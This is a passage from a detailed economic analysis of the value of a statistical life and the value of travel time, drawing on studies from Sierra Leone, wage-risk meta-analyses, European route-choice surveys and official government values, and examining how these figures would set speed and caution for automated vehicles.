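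The thresholds are also very sensitive to the value placed on travel time. When van Benthem replaced the after-tax wage with the Department of Transportation's guidelines, which value most personal travel at 60% of the average wage, the driver's threshold fell from $6.02 million to $2.36 million, and the threshold with all social costs included fell from $0.87 million to $0.08 million. In the latter case, injuries, fuel and illness almost outweigh the time saved, even without counting deaths.

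### Crossing the water to Freetown

Sierra Leone's international airport is across an estuary from the capital, Freetown, and there is no bridge. León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, studied how travellers got across. In August and September 2012, they interviewed 561 people, who described 1,793 trips going back to 2005.

| Crossing | Fare | Time | Deaths per 100,000 passenger trips |
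|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry and bus | $2 | 100 minutes | 4.43 |
| Water taxi | $40 | 45 minutes | 2.55 |
| Hovercraft | $35–60 | 40 minutes | 3.88 |
| Helicopter | Highest | 12 minutes | 18.41 |

Each choice sets an upper or lower limit on the traveller's VSL. The water taxi costs $38 more than the ferry, saves 55 minutes and cuts the risk of death by 1.88 in 100,000. For someone who earns $13 an hour, the time saved is worth about $12, so the extra safety costs $26. Dividing $26 by the reduction in risk gives about $1.4 million. A well-informed passenger on that wage who cared only about money, time and safety would take the water taxi if their VSL were above $1.4 million and the ferry if it were below.

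León and Miguel combine all the trips in a statistical model in which the appeal of a crossing rises with the chance of surviving it and falls with its total cost, including time priced at the traveller's wage. If *β*₁ is the effect of survival and *β*₂ the effect of cost, then

VSL = −*β*₁ ÷ *β*₂.

The hovercraft and helicopter were often out of service, so the same person sometimes chose from different sets of options, which helps to identify second choices. The average VSL was $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the others, who came mostly from richer countries. Both figures have wide margins of error. The African figure was $295,000 before León and Miguel allowed for comfort, noise, crowding and similar differences between the crossings.

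These African travellers were not typical of the continent. They earned $29.90 an hour on average, after adjustment for local prices, and 77% had a university degree. The others earned $47.60. Dividing each group's VSL by its wage gives almost the same number of hours per life:

| Choice | What the figure is | Hours per life |
|---|---|---|
| US states, 65 mph limit | Upper bound, counting passengers | 212,000 |
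| Drivers in three western US states | Threshold for driving faster | 392,000 |
| African travellers, Sierra Leone | Estimate | 19,300 |
| Other travellers, Sierra Leone | Estimate | 19,400 |

The close match in Sierra Leone may be luck, given the margins of error. But the gap between these travellers and the American figures is too large for poverty to explain. The non-African group was well paid and still accepted far more risk per hour saved than the 700,000 hours per life implied by the official American values. People willing to fly to Sierra Leone may be unusually relaxed about danger, though, and many travellers were wrong about which crossing was safest.

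León and Miguel also found that richer travellers had a somewhat higher VSL, and that travellers who believed fate decides what happens to them had a lower one. Differences in earnings, fatalism and expected lifespan together accounted for about a third of the VSL gap between the African and other travellers, although expected lifespan contributed little.

Replacing the official American values with the speed-limit study's figure of 212,000 hours would raise the best speed for the car on the open road from 88 to 109 km/h and multiply deaths per kilometre by 2.4.

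### Pay for dangerous work

Most American estimates of the VSL come from jobs instead of roads. Roofers face more danger than clerks, and if workers know this, employers have to pay something extra to fill the dangerous jobs. Viscusi (2018), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, gives the standard equation:

hourly wage = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × annual risk of death + effects of education, region, industry and so on.

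The coefficient *β*₁ is the extra hourly pay per unit of risk. Multiplying it by 2,000, the hours in a full working year, gives the VSL. The workers mentioned earlier earn $1,000 a year more for a 1 in 10,000 risk, a premium of 50 cents an hour. Most studies use the logarithm of the wage instead, which makes the premium a percentage of pay.

It is hard to separate pay for danger from everything else that affects wages. A dangerous job may also be dirty or outdoors, or attract workers with skills that no survey records. Small changes in the equation can therefore change the result substantially. Viscusi collected 1,025 estimates of the value of a statistical life from 68 studies, with an average of $12.0 million in 2015 dollars and a median of $9.7 million. One in twenty was below −$1.7 million, and one in twenty was above $35.7 million. A negative value would mean that workers accept lower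 pay for more dangerous work.

Researchers and journals are more likely to publish some VSL estimates than others. A researcher who finds a negative VSL may suspect a mistake and change the equation or drop the result, while an implausibly high one attracts less suspicion. Small, noisy studies also need a large estimate to reach statistical significance. Ashenfelter and Greenstone illustrate the effect by treating each of their 21 states as a separate study. The average estimate across all 21 was $1.14 million. Only three estimates were statistically significant, and if journals had published just those, the average would have been $2.31 million.

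Viscusi looks for the same pattern in the wage studies. Noisy estimates there tend to be higher than precise ones, whereas they would scatter evenly around the precise ones if nobody had filtered the results. A regression of the estimated value of a statistical life on its standard error can estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

Applied on its own, that correction cuts the average from $12 million to $137,000. But precise and noisy studies also differ in their data, their methods and the workers they cover. When Viscusi adjusts for these differences and assumes a study with the features he considers desirable, the corrected value is $8.1 million. For American studies that use the government's verified census of deaths at work, it is $11.4 million.

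The corrected VSL is much lower, at $3.5 million, if the analysis uses only the estimate that each study's authors thought best. An earlier correction, also using one estimate per study, had cut the average VSL by 70–80%. Viscusi argues that authors choose estimates that agree with earlier research, which adds another bias, and that the full set is therefore more reliable. That seems reasonable, but the corrected value still ranges from $3.5 million to $11.4 million, depending on which results from the same 68 studies the analyst includes and which features the analyst prefers.

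*A two-stage random-effects estimator for meta-analyses* (Newbold, Dockins and colleagues, 2025) lists a dozen earlier attempts to pool VSL estimates, some of them from surveys. The typical range is $5.2 million to $9.5 million in 2020 dollars. The paper also describes the economist Spencer Banzhaf's mixture of such results, which has a mean of $7.6 million and a 90% interval from $2.0 million to $13.1 million. After adjustment for inflation, the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million is near the top of that interval.

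Wages also depend on what employers offer. In Viscusi's analysis, estimates for nonwhite workers were about $11 million lower than for other workers, which means they received little or no extra pay for danger. Viscusi attributes this to worse job offers, not to less concern about dying. A wage study that ignored this would mistake the effect of worse offers for a difference in workers' preferences.

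### How mistakes change the implied price

Suppose a driver speeds up until the last minute saved seems just worth the added danger. A researcher who knows the true time and risk will infer

implied VSL = driver's VSL × (true time saved ÷ time the driver thinks it saves) × (risk the driver thinks it adds ÷ true added risk).

If the driver's beliefs are correct, both brackets equal one. A driver who thinks speeding up saves twice as much time as it does will seem to value life half as much as they actually do.

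Drivers consistently misjudge how much time they save by speeding up. According to Peer, in *The time-saving bias, speed choices and driving behavior*, they underestimate the saving when they start from a low speed and overestimate it when they start from a high one. Over 10 km, going from 30 to 40 km/h saves five minutes, while going from 70 to 110 km/h saves only about three, even though the increase in speed is four times as large and so looks more impressive. A driver who believed that the second change also saved five minutes would overestimate the saving by 60%, and a VSL calculated from the actual saving would be nearly 40% too low. Peer found that drivers with a strong bias more often chose speeds that were too high.

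In town the error is reversed. A driver who underestimates the time saved by going from 30 to 40 km/h has less reason to speed up, and so seems to value life more than they do. But a driver who is late for an appointment may work backwards from the arrival time. If they underestimate what 40 km/h would save, they may conclude that they need to drive at 50, and the implied VSL is then too low.

Mistakes about danger can be just as large. In Sierra Leone, 63% of travellers correctly named the helicopter as the most dangerous crossing, but 60% thought the ferry was the safest and only 7% named the water taxi, which had the best safety record. Among people who took the ferry, 84% gave safety as a reason. In León and Miguel's model, these people accepted extra danger to save $38, but many of them thought they were avoiding danger. The ferry accounted for 57% of the trips in the sample, so this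 mismatch probably lowers the estimated VSL.

León and Miguel doubt that poor information explains their results, because the results hardly changed when they left out first-time visitors and were similar for Sierra Leoneans and other Africans. But neither check would detect a mistake that experienced and local travellers share with everyone else, and a belief held by 60% of the sample is likely to be such a mistake.

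Researchers can get the risk wrong too. Some wage studies used death rates from partial, voluntary reports by employers, which blur the difference between safe and dangerous jobs. The median American VSL estimate is $11.1 million in studies that used the verified census of workplace deaths and $4.0 million in studies that did not. Better records may not explain all of that difference, but this kind of error usually lowers the implied VSL.

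Habit can raise or lower the VSL implied by a driver's speed. In Oregon before the 1987 change, rural interstates had 0.82 fatal accidents per 100 million miles and other main rural roads had 3.76, although both had a 55 mph limit. A driver who did 55 on both out of habit would accept 4.6 times as much danger on the other roads to save the same time. If deaths rise equally steeply with speed on both types of road, the same driver's implied VSL would be 4.6 times as high on the interstate. Software that copies human drivers could learn this inconsistency.

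Enforcement makes drivers seem more careful than they are. Someone who keeps to 60 mph to avoid a fine appears to be doing so to avoid a crash. In van Benthem's study, traffic sped up by 3–4 mph when the limit rose, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. In the earlier formula, the best speed varies with the VSL to the power −1/5 if *k* is 4. Estimating the VSL from traffic at 60 mph that would otherwise have gone 3 or 4 mph faster therefore overstates it by about 28–38%. The true error is probably larger, because the new limit also held some drivers back.

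People who take a risk may also mind it less than others do. Workers who are calm about heights become roofers, so a VSL estimated from their pay is too low for everyone else. This problem is smaller among local people using Sierra Leone's airport, because any of them who wants to fly must first cross the water. It remains for foreigners, because the data leave out those who stayed at home.

Some wage studies try to remove the effect of this sorting by using only differences in risk that workers did not choose. Viscusi finds that, across the full set of results, such estimates are about $0.5 million higher than others, all else equal. Among the authors' favourite estimates, the gap is $12.8 million, but that figure depends on only about five of the 68 studies. Both gaps suggest that sorting makes the VSL look too low, but the second is about 25 times the first.

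## What surveys find, and whether surveys or choices should govern

Drivers and workers often misjudge the dangers they accept, so a researcher studying their choices has to guess how large they thought the risk was. In a survey, the researcher can state the risk and ask people what they would choose. Surveys can also cover risks that have no market price, such as the danger a car poses to pedestrians. But respondents don't have to pay the toll or run the risk they choose, which causes other problems.

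### From survey answers to hours per life

The most direct method, contingent valuation, is to ask people how much they would pay for a given reduction in risk. In *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, written for the US Department of Transportation, Trottenberg and Rivkin (2013) explain that someone who would pay $1,000 to cut their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 should pay about $2,000 to cut it by 2 in 10,000. If they say $1,000 both times, their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million by the first answer and $5 million by the second. Trottenberg and Rivkin report that surveys have not consistently avoided this problem.

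Route-choice experiments are less direct. Respondents choose between two routes that differ in time, cost and danger, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much each difference influenced the choices. Rizzi and Ortúzar used this method for Chilean motorways in *Stated preference in the valuation of interurban road safety* and found that people favoured safer routes.

The more recent VALOR project surveyed 8,002 people in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands in the autumn of 2020 (Schoeters, Large and colleagues, 2022, *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries*). Each person imagined driving 50 km alone on a motorway that carried 20 million vehicles a year, and made eight choices between two routes. A route cost between €5.50 and €10 and took between 28 and 52 minutes. Each year, between 1 and 22 drivers died on it and between 3 and 138 were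 seriously injured. The instructions described the danger as being hit by another driver, so that respondents would not assume they could avoid it by driving carefully.

The choices fit a model in which each route has the score

score = −(0.240 × euros + 0.065 × minutes + 0.074 × deaths a year + 0.011 × serious injuries a year).

The average driver therefore values one fewer death a year as much as saving 0.074 ÷ 0.065 = 1.14 minutes per trip. Over 20 million trips, that is 22.8 million minutes, or 380,000 hours per life. Money cancels out of this calculation. The published averages, a VSL of €6.19 million and a VTT of €16.10 an hour, give a similar 384,000 hours.

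| Country | VSL | VTT per hour | Hours per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | €5.94 million | €17.20 | 345,000 |
| France | €5.35 million | €12.90 | 415,000 |
| Germany | €7.35 million | €19.00 | 387,000 |
| Netherlands | €6.29 million | €16.40 | 384,000 |

French respondents put the lowest price on a life but would give up the most travel time to save one. Schoeters and colleagues suggest that the French may pay more attention to costs because they are used to toll roads, which would lower the money values they place on both life and time. A vehicle's planner needs only the ratio of these two values, so on these figures automated vehicles should drive most cautiously in France.

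*Estimating the willingness-to-pay and value of risk reduction for car occupants* (Hensher, Rose and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 213 drivers in New South Wales, who each made ten choices between routes based on a recent trip. The VSL was A$6.37 million in Sydney and A$6.30 million elsewhere. Dividing these figures by the values of time estimated from the same choices gives roughly 350,000 hours per life for slow traffic in Sydney, 520,000 for free-flowing traffic there, and 290,000 outside the city. The drivers saw the number of deaths on each route but not how many people used it, so Hensher and colleagues had to work out the risk afterwards from regional traffic statistics.

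VALOR's survey figure of 384,000 hours is well above the 212,000 hours that Ashenfelter and Greenstone's speed-limit study implies after van Benthem's adjustment for passengers. If both figures applied to the car on the open road, switching from the survey figure to the behavioural one would raise its best speed by about 13% and deaths per kilometre by about 60%. The two figures come from different continents and decades, so the gap between them doesn't reliably measure how far surveys and behaviour disagree.

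### How stable the answers are

The design of the questions may explain much of the VALOR result. Schoeters and colleagues spaced the options evenly, in steps of €1.50, 8 minutes, 7 deaths and 45 serious injuries. They chose these sizes so that each step would matter about equally to someone whose values matched the findings of earlier research. In the fitted model, a step in deaths counts for 0.52, a step in minutes for 0.52 and a step in serious injuries for 0.50.

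The model would produce this result if the earlier research was right, but also if respondents mostly counted steps and paid little attention to their size. In that case the estimate comes from the step sizes chosen for the survey, because 8 minutes × 20 million trips ÷ 7 deaths is 381,000 hours per life. If the steps had been 14 deaths instead of 7, the same answers would have given half as many hours. Schoeters and colleagues recommend studying how the results depend on the levels. Without such a test, the sample of 8,002 makes the figure look more reliable than it is.

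Many respondents also didn't trade one thing against another. One of the eight choices was a check in which one route was clearly better, and 445 people picked the worse one. A third of the rest always decided by a single feature, including 991 who always took the fastest route and 705 who always took the one with the fewest deaths. Schoeters and colleagues excluded most of these people because the model assumes that everyone is willing to make trade-offs. Including them barely changed the VSL, which rose from €6.19 million to €6.35 million. But people who refuse to accept any extra deaths to save time object to the trade itself, and the average VSL doesn't measure that objection.

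Some people contradicted themselves within a few minutes. Of those who always took the fastest route, 343 said they did so because speed mattered a great deal to them. When then asked directly about money and time, 244 of them gave a lower value of time than the average for people who had been willing to take slower routes.

People also tend to say they would pay more than they do pay. Murphy and colleagues' *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005) pooled 28 studies of many kinds of goods and found that the median hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one. Correcting a VSL for this exaggeration would raise the best speed by about 6%. But if people exaggerate what they would pay to save time by the same proportion, the hours per life need no correction.

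Researchers can test whether people's survey answers about travel time match the choices they make when the time and money are real. Fayyaz, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) had the same people make ordinary survey choices and choices in a driving simulator, where they sat through the journey and paid any toll with real money. A similar test for crash risk would be unethical because it would expose people to a real chance of death. Schoeters and colleagues asked respondents whether the survey choices seemed realistic, and excluding the 35% who had doubts raised the value of a statistical life only to €6.40 million. But even people who found the choices realistic might not act as they said they would.

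The wording of the question also matters, because people usually demand more money to accept a loss than they would pay for an equal gain. Tunçel and Hammitt's *A New Meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA Disparity* (2014) found that, across many kinds of goods, the amount people demanded was on average a little over three times the amount they would pay. Almost all the values in use come from questions about paying for safety, yet a pedestrian beside a faster car has to accept danger. If half the deaths are outside the car and those count three times as much, the average VSL doubles and the best speed on the open road drops from 88 to 77 km/h. But if the automated car replaces a more dangerous human driver, the pedestrian gains safety overall, and the question about paying may be the right one.

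### How safe an automated car has to be

Surveys about automated vehicles usually ask how safe the cars must be before people would accept them. According to Claims Journal's *Survey* (2018), a study in *Risk Analysis* found that the public wanted them to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars, which means cutting the risk by 75–80%. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) reviews later experiments, which also found that people demand cars much safer than human drivers.

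*How safe is safe enough?* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 people and traces these demands to two biases. People distrust algorithms, and they think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they crash half as often as the average driver would need a car to be twice as safe as average just to match their own driving. Most drivers can in fact be safer than average, because a small number of drunk or reckless drivers can raise the average crash rate. But a driver who is safer than average can still reasonably want other people's cars to drive themselves.

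People outside the car may be less demanding. The same 2026 review cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues, in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. In a University of Texas at Austin survey, about one in five Americans said they would cross in front of a self-driving car more readily than in front of one with a human driver. If they do, more people will step out in front of automated cars, and a car whose planning software relies on today's pedestrian behaviour will drive too fast.

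Waymo's cars already meet the 2018 standard for injuries. They have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, which makes them more than five times as safe. There is too little data to tell whether they meet the standard for deaths. Passengers were riding before this evidence existed, and much of it comes from their trips. Yet in a Gallup poll, 58% of Americans thought the roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars, and only 19% preferred all or mostly driverless ones. Riders are not a random sample of the public, and someone who accepts a single ride may still oppose wider use of the technology.

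The demand for a car five times as safe is also hard to reconcile with an objective that puts a price on crash risk. If software became five times as safe at every speed, a planner with a fixed VSL would use most of the gain to drive faster. It would stay at 88 km/h and keep the whole gain as safety only if its VSL were also five times as high, about $69 million. Respondents may not have meant to endorse that price. They were judging whether to accept a technology, and a safety standard for the whole fleet may express their view better than a higher VSL.

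### The driving style people want

People seem to want an automated car to drive more carefully than they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues compared people's own driving in a simulator with the style they preferred as passengers. Participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, and tended to choose the style they mistakenly believed was theirs.

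This makes it hard to learn people's preferences from their driving. These drivers would find a car that copied them too aggressive, and one that drove the way they describe themselves driving about right. But the participants judged how the ride felt, and a ride can feel calm without being safe. For example, a car that keeps a steady 20 mph past the parked vans may be more comfortable than one that brakes to 10 and speeds up again.

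Comfort can still affect safety if a passenger can take over the driving. An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) warned that passengers who feel unsafe or uncomfortable may intervene and create a new danger. In a robotaxi without usable controls, an unhappy passenger can only complain, ask to get out or use another service next time. The operator can learn from low ratings and lost customers that people disliked the ride, but not whether the car took too much risk or too little.

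### Should behaviour decide?

The best argument for following behaviour is that people bear the consequences of their choices. A driver who speeds up arrives sooner and faces the danger, so the choice shows how much risk they will actually accept to save time. Following behaviour also respects people's preferences. If a well-informed adult would rather save ten minutes than avoid a tiny risk to themselves, a designer who makes the car go slower needs a better reason than preferring caution.

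Andersson (2018), in *Road Safety and Willingness to Pay*, argues that money values for safety should reflect individuals' preferences, and that in a world without market failures, people's own decisions would produce the best result for society. Andersson adds, however, that road safety has obvious market failures, because travellers lack information, share the benefits of safer roads, and impose danger on one another.

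Experience doesn't correct drivers' mistakes about danger the way it might correct a mistake about which lane is quicker. The European Commission points out that individual drivers benefit from speed on ordinary trips but hardly ever experience the harm to safety. Someone can drive too fast for forty years without experiencing anything that prompts them to slow down. Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, note that most American drivers acknowledge that excessive speed makes crashes more likely and more severe, yet speeding remains widespread. Those who speed anyway may have weighed the risk and accepted it, or they may be acting from habit.

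Even a driver who makes no mistakes may choose a speed that they wouldn't choose for everyone. *Social values behind the wheel* (2026) treats speeding as a social dilemma, in which each driver saves a little time by going faster while part of the danger falls on other people. Everyone might prefer slower traffic and still speed, because a driver who slows down alone gets little of the benefit. A company that sets the speed of a whole fleet isn't in that position, so it has no reason to copy the speeds that individual drivers choose.

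Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about the collective choice. *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?* (2017) reports five experiments in which people chose a route for themselves or chose between routes or policies as citizens. As citizens, they gave substantially more weight to safety relative to travel time. In *The consumer-citizen duality*, Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee then ran four more experiments and asked people to explain the difference.

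Some of their explanations concern how drivers see danger. Drivers regard the risk on one trip as trivial, believe they are safer than average, and think they can control what happens. The last two beliefs make little sense in an automated car, because the same software drives everyone and the passenger does not control the car. So even if people's choices fairly reflect what they want while driving, they may be a poor guide to what they want as passengers.

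Other explanations concern the government's duty of care. Respondents said that the government should make roads safe so drivers can take the fastest route without worrying about accidents. If drivers choose fast routes because they trust someone else to have dealt with the danger, their choices don't show that they care little about safety. An automated car company that drew that conclusion would be using their trust as a reason to protect them less.

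Citizens' answers have weaknesses too. Survey respondents can ask for slower cars without experiencing the delay, and they may want to appear responsible. Concern for other people can also lead to double counting. Randsdorp (2020), in *Altruistic preferences in the Willingness to Allocate Public Budget approach*, distinguishes wanting other people to be safer, whether or not they care about it, from wanting them to get whatever they value. If a citizen has only the second kind of concern, the others' own VSL and VTT already include it, and adding it would count the same benefit twice.

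### Preferences with the mistakes taken out

A third option is to follow the preferences people would have if they were well informed. Researchers could estimate these by correcting observed behaviour for known errors. Suppose a driver's speed implies a VSL of $5 million, but the driver overestimates the time saved by 60% and thinks the added danger is half its true size. The corrected VSL is 5 × 1.6 × 2 = $16 million. Researchers could also give people the facts and see whether they choose differently. In a survey of food delivery riders in Amsterdam and Copenhagen, *Estimating the value of safety against road crashes* found that showing riders how safe each route was could persuade them to take safer routes, even longer ones.

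It is hard to decide what counts as a mistake. A driver who thinks that driving at 110 km/h saves five minutes when it saves three is wrong. But a passenger who minds a death caused by software more than one caused by a person may understand the statistics. A researcher who corrected this preference would be replacing the passenger's values with their own. The method works best for beliefs about minutes and crash rates, which have right answers.

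Deliberative research gives people information and time to discuss it before they answer. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues used it for the UK Department for Transport to explore how the public understands the new legal benchmark that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Randsdorp describes a related method, participatory value evaluation, in which citizens advise the government on a set of policies after seeing each policy's effects and the budget limits.

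A panel on driving speed could consider specific speeds rather than the value of a life in the abstract. In the open-road example, slowing every car from 88 to 77 km/h would prevent about 1.9 deaths and add 1.6 million hours of travel time per billion kilometres driven. Choosing the lower speed would mean the panel accepted at least 870,000 hours of extra travel per life saved, and keeping the higher speed would mean it rejected that rate. The members could also learn how many of the people killed would be outside the cars, a risk that no driver's behaviour fully takes into account.

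Panels are small, can be swayed by the people who prepare their briefings, and can't answer every question a planner faces. But they suit the question of how much danger a fleet may impose on others, because pedestrians never made a choice that would reveal their preference. In the Texas survey, three in four Americans thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. Passengers' own choices, corrected for factual mistakes, seem the better starting point for valuing their time and the danger to themselves, because they get both the benefit and most of the harm.

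### Why America used wages and Britain used surveys

Governments have already had to choose between these kinds of evidence. Trottenberg and Rivkin explain that the US Department of Transportation consulted five economists, including Krupnick and Viscusi. All five advised it to use only wage studies from the previous ten years that drew on the verified census of workplace deaths. The department found 15 studies based on that census and used nine, excluding others because they covered narrow groups or used methods that gave implausibly high values.

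Trottenberg and Rivkin give practical reasons for preferring wage data. Survey answers are hypothetical and often don't rise in proportion to the risk. Purchases are hard to interpret, since someone who buys a $50 bicycle helmet may value the protection at far more than $50, or may partly like the style. Wage data had improved, and some newer studies followed workers who changed jobs and compared each person's pay at different levels of danger.

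None of this shows that a roofer's pay is a good guide to how fast a passenger wants to travel. When a study gave several estimates, the department also generally used the one its author seemed to think best, a practice Viscusi criticised five years later.

Britain's value of a statistical life (VSL) came from surveys. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, reviews the approach, including contingent valuation and the standard gamble. Carthy, Chilton and colleagues combined these two methods in 1998 so that respondents didn't have to put a price on a tiny risk of death. They first asked what people would pay to avoid a particular injury and what compensation they would want for suffering it. They then asked what risk of death people would accept from a treatment that would otherwise cure them completely. If someone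 values avoiding the injury at £10,000 and would accept a 1 in 100 risk of death to cure it, the VSL is £10,000 × 100 = £1 million.

This makes each question easier but multiplies the errors. If the same person would accept only a 1 in 200 risk, the VSL doubles to £2 million, and few people can say with confidence which of those risks they would take. Surveys do let researchers ask a cross-section of the public about road injuries, whereas a wage study covers only people with jobs. According to *How do we define the human costs of road crashes?*, by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, the Netherlands and most other European countries also rely on what people are willing to pay, usually measured with questionnaires.

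### The same choice inside training

Engineers make this choice too when they decide how driving software should learn. Software that imitates human drivers learns from revealed preferences. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. Software trained on those drivers will learn to drive at 80. With *k* = 4, the VSL at which a given speed is best falls with the fifth power of that speed, so going from 65 to 80 mph cuts the implied VSL by about 65%. Nobody on the engineering team has to choose the lower price, or even know about it. (Keeping to 65 when everyone else is doing 80 may be dangerous too, as Wongpiromsarn points out, so part of the higher speed may be caution.)

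Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective that would best explain how people drive, rather than copying their driving directly. This produces weights that an engineer can inspect. But the usual methods assume that people pursue their goals fairly well, apart from random slips, so a consistent mistake looks like a preference. If drivers underestimate the danger of a wet road, the inferred weights will understate how much they care about safety in the rain.

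Adding a model of drivers' beliefs could fix this in principle, but speeds alone can't show which model is right. A driver with a VSL of $5 million who knows the risk will choose the same speed as one with a VSL of $10 million who thinks the risk is half its actual size. To tell them apart, the engineer needs other evidence about what drivers believe, and the obvious way to get it is to ask them.

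Other software learns from people's comparisons. People watch two drives and say which they prefer, and the software fits an objective *G* to their answers. The usual model is

chance of preferring drive A = exp(*G*(A)) ÷ [exp(*G*(A)) + exp(*G*(B))].

Schoeters and colleagues use the same formula for the chance that someone picks one route over another. Training on comparisons is therefore much like a route-choice survey that uses videos instead of tables, and the answers can have the same faults. People may react to one car passing closer to a cyclist without much regard to how much closer, and they face no consequences if they choose wrongly.

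Videos also don't show the risk of each drive, whereas the VALOR survey gave respondents the number of deaths on each route. A viewer comparing two uneventful drives past the parked vans can see that one car took eleven seconds longer, but not that one drive carried a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a child and the other 1 in 100 million. An objective fitted to such answers would probably reflect which drives look safe and which feel slow, and could undervalue a precaution whose benefit isn't visible. Engineers could display the estimated risk beside each video, but viewers would then have to make sense of very small probabilities, the same difficulty that made the direct survey questions unreliable.

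## Official values, country differences and the appraisal of speed rules

An engineer who doesn't trust viewers to compare such small risks could instead use the official VSL and VTT that transport ministries publish. These values would be easy to copy into a driving objective, but they differ a great deal between countries, and governments have adopted speed rules that failed their own appraisals and rejected others that passed.

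### The American and British values

The official American VSL rises every year with prices and real incomes. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, it was $9.1 million in 2012, $13.7 million in 2024 and $14.2 million in 2025. The department sets VTT as a percentage of earnings, so the two values rise together and their ratio, in hours per life, hardly changes.

The newest VTT is in 2024 dollars, so it should be paired with the 2024 VSL. A worked example in the US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses a VTT of $21.80 an hour and a VSL of $13.7 million, which gives 628,000 hours per life, or about 72 years. Dividing the 2025 VSL by the 2024 VTT would overstate the figure by about 4%.

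Caltrans lists $21.80 an hour as the value for local personal trips, but this is probably the average for all local trips, including business ones. The US Department of Transportation's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024) gives values, in 2023 dollars, of $19.40 an hour for local personal trips, $21.10 for the average local trip and $27.10 for long-distance personal trips. The long-distance value has since risen 4% to $28.20. The same increase would take the personal value to about $20.20 and the average to about $21.90, so $21.80 fits only the average. Using $20.20 makes hours per life 678,000 and lowers the best speed on the open road only slightly, from 88 km/h to just under 87.

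Britain places a much lower value on preventing a death. The Department for Transport put it at £1,703,822 in 2012 prices, up from the £1.14 million in 2000 prices that a minister reported to Parliament (Hansard, 2002). The value rises with prices and incomes and is now above £2 million, but TRL notes that the valuation method dates from the 1990s.

British values of time changed more abruptly. The Department for Transport's *Understanding and Valuing Impacts of Transport Investment* compares the old values with those from the 2014–15 national survey, all in 2010 prices. The value for commuting rose from £6.81 an hour to £10.01, while the value for other trips outside work fell from £6.04 to £4.57. At the 2012 value of a death, the hours per life fell from about 250,000 to 170,000 for commuting and rose from about 280,000 to 370,000 for the other trips. Because of this one survey, a planner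 that used the official values would have driven commuters about 8% faster and shoppers about 5% slower.

The two governments agree much more closely on how injuries compare with deaths. In the American guidance, a death costs as much as 10.5 incapacitating injuries or 112 "possible" injuries. In the British figures, it costs as much as 8.9 serious injuries or 115 slight ones. The categories don't match exactly, but the ratios are close enough that a designer could use either set. The American guidance puts the cost of an incapacitating injury at about $1.25 million. At that value, slowing for the parked vans is worth the 11 seconds if it cuts the chance of such an injury by about 1 in 20 million, even if it prevents no deaths.

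### Does hours per life vary less than VSL?

Richer people tend to pay more for both safety and time savings. If the two values rise with income at the same rate, dividing VSL by the value of an hour cancels out the effect of income, so hours per life should vary less between countries than VSL does.

Australia and the Netherlands help to test this. Australia's federal guidance put the VSL at A$4.2 million in 2014, and its transport guidance valued an hour of private travel at A$14.99 in 2013, or 40% of average full-time hourly earnings. By 2024 the VSL had reached A$5.7 million, and earnings had risen about as fast. For the Netherlands, the table uses the national VTT for car travel and the Dutch VSL from the VALOR survey.

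| Country and type of trip | VSL | VTT per hour | Hours per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, local personal | $13.2 million (2023) | $19.40 (2023) | 680,000 |
| United States, average local | $13.7 million (2024) | $21.80 (2024) | 628,000 |
| Netherlands, car | €6.29 million (2020) | €10.42 (2022) | 604,000 |
| Britain, other non-work | £1.70 million (2012) | £4.57 (2010) | 373,000 |
| Australia, private | A$4.2 million (2014) | A$14.99 (2013) | 280,000 |
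| Britain, commuting | £1.70 million (2012) | £10.01 (2010) | 170,000 |

Converting the figures to the same price year would change the British and Australian rows by only a few per cent, but it would raise the Dutch figure to nearly 700,000 because of two years of high inflation.

At the exchange rates of the time, the American VSL was 3.4 times the British one in 2012, 2.5 times the Australian one in 2014 and 1.6 times the Dutch one in 2020. The American figure for hours per life is 2.4 times the Australian one and roughly equal to the Dutch one. It is 1.8 times the British figure for non-work trips other than commuting, but four times the British figure for commuting, because the American guidance values a commute like any other personal trip. So hours per life does not clearly vary less than VSL across this small group of countries.

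These are all rich countries, so there isn't much difference in income to cancel out. Most of the spread comes from how and when each government measured its values. America's VSL comes from wages and Britain's from surveys in the 1990s. The London Economic reports a proposal in an academic study to raise Britain's value from about £1.8 million to £8.59 million. That would make British hours per life nearly five times as high, above the American level for both commuting and other non-work trips.

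In 2023 New Zealand raised its official VSL from under NZ$5 million to NZ$12.5 million after new survey work. If the value of time had stayed the same, a planner that used the official figures would have slowed down by about a sixth, even though New Zealanders' concern about dying had presumably not grown by the same proportion as the VSL.

With *k* = 4, a car using the British commuting values would drive 32% faster than one using the American personal values, and would kill three times as many people per kilometre.

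### Carrying a value to a country without studies

Many poorer countries have no reliable studies of what their people would pay for safety. Economists usually fill the gap by taking a VSL from a richer country and adjusting it for income:

VSL in country B = VSL in country A × (income in B ÷ income in A)^*η*.

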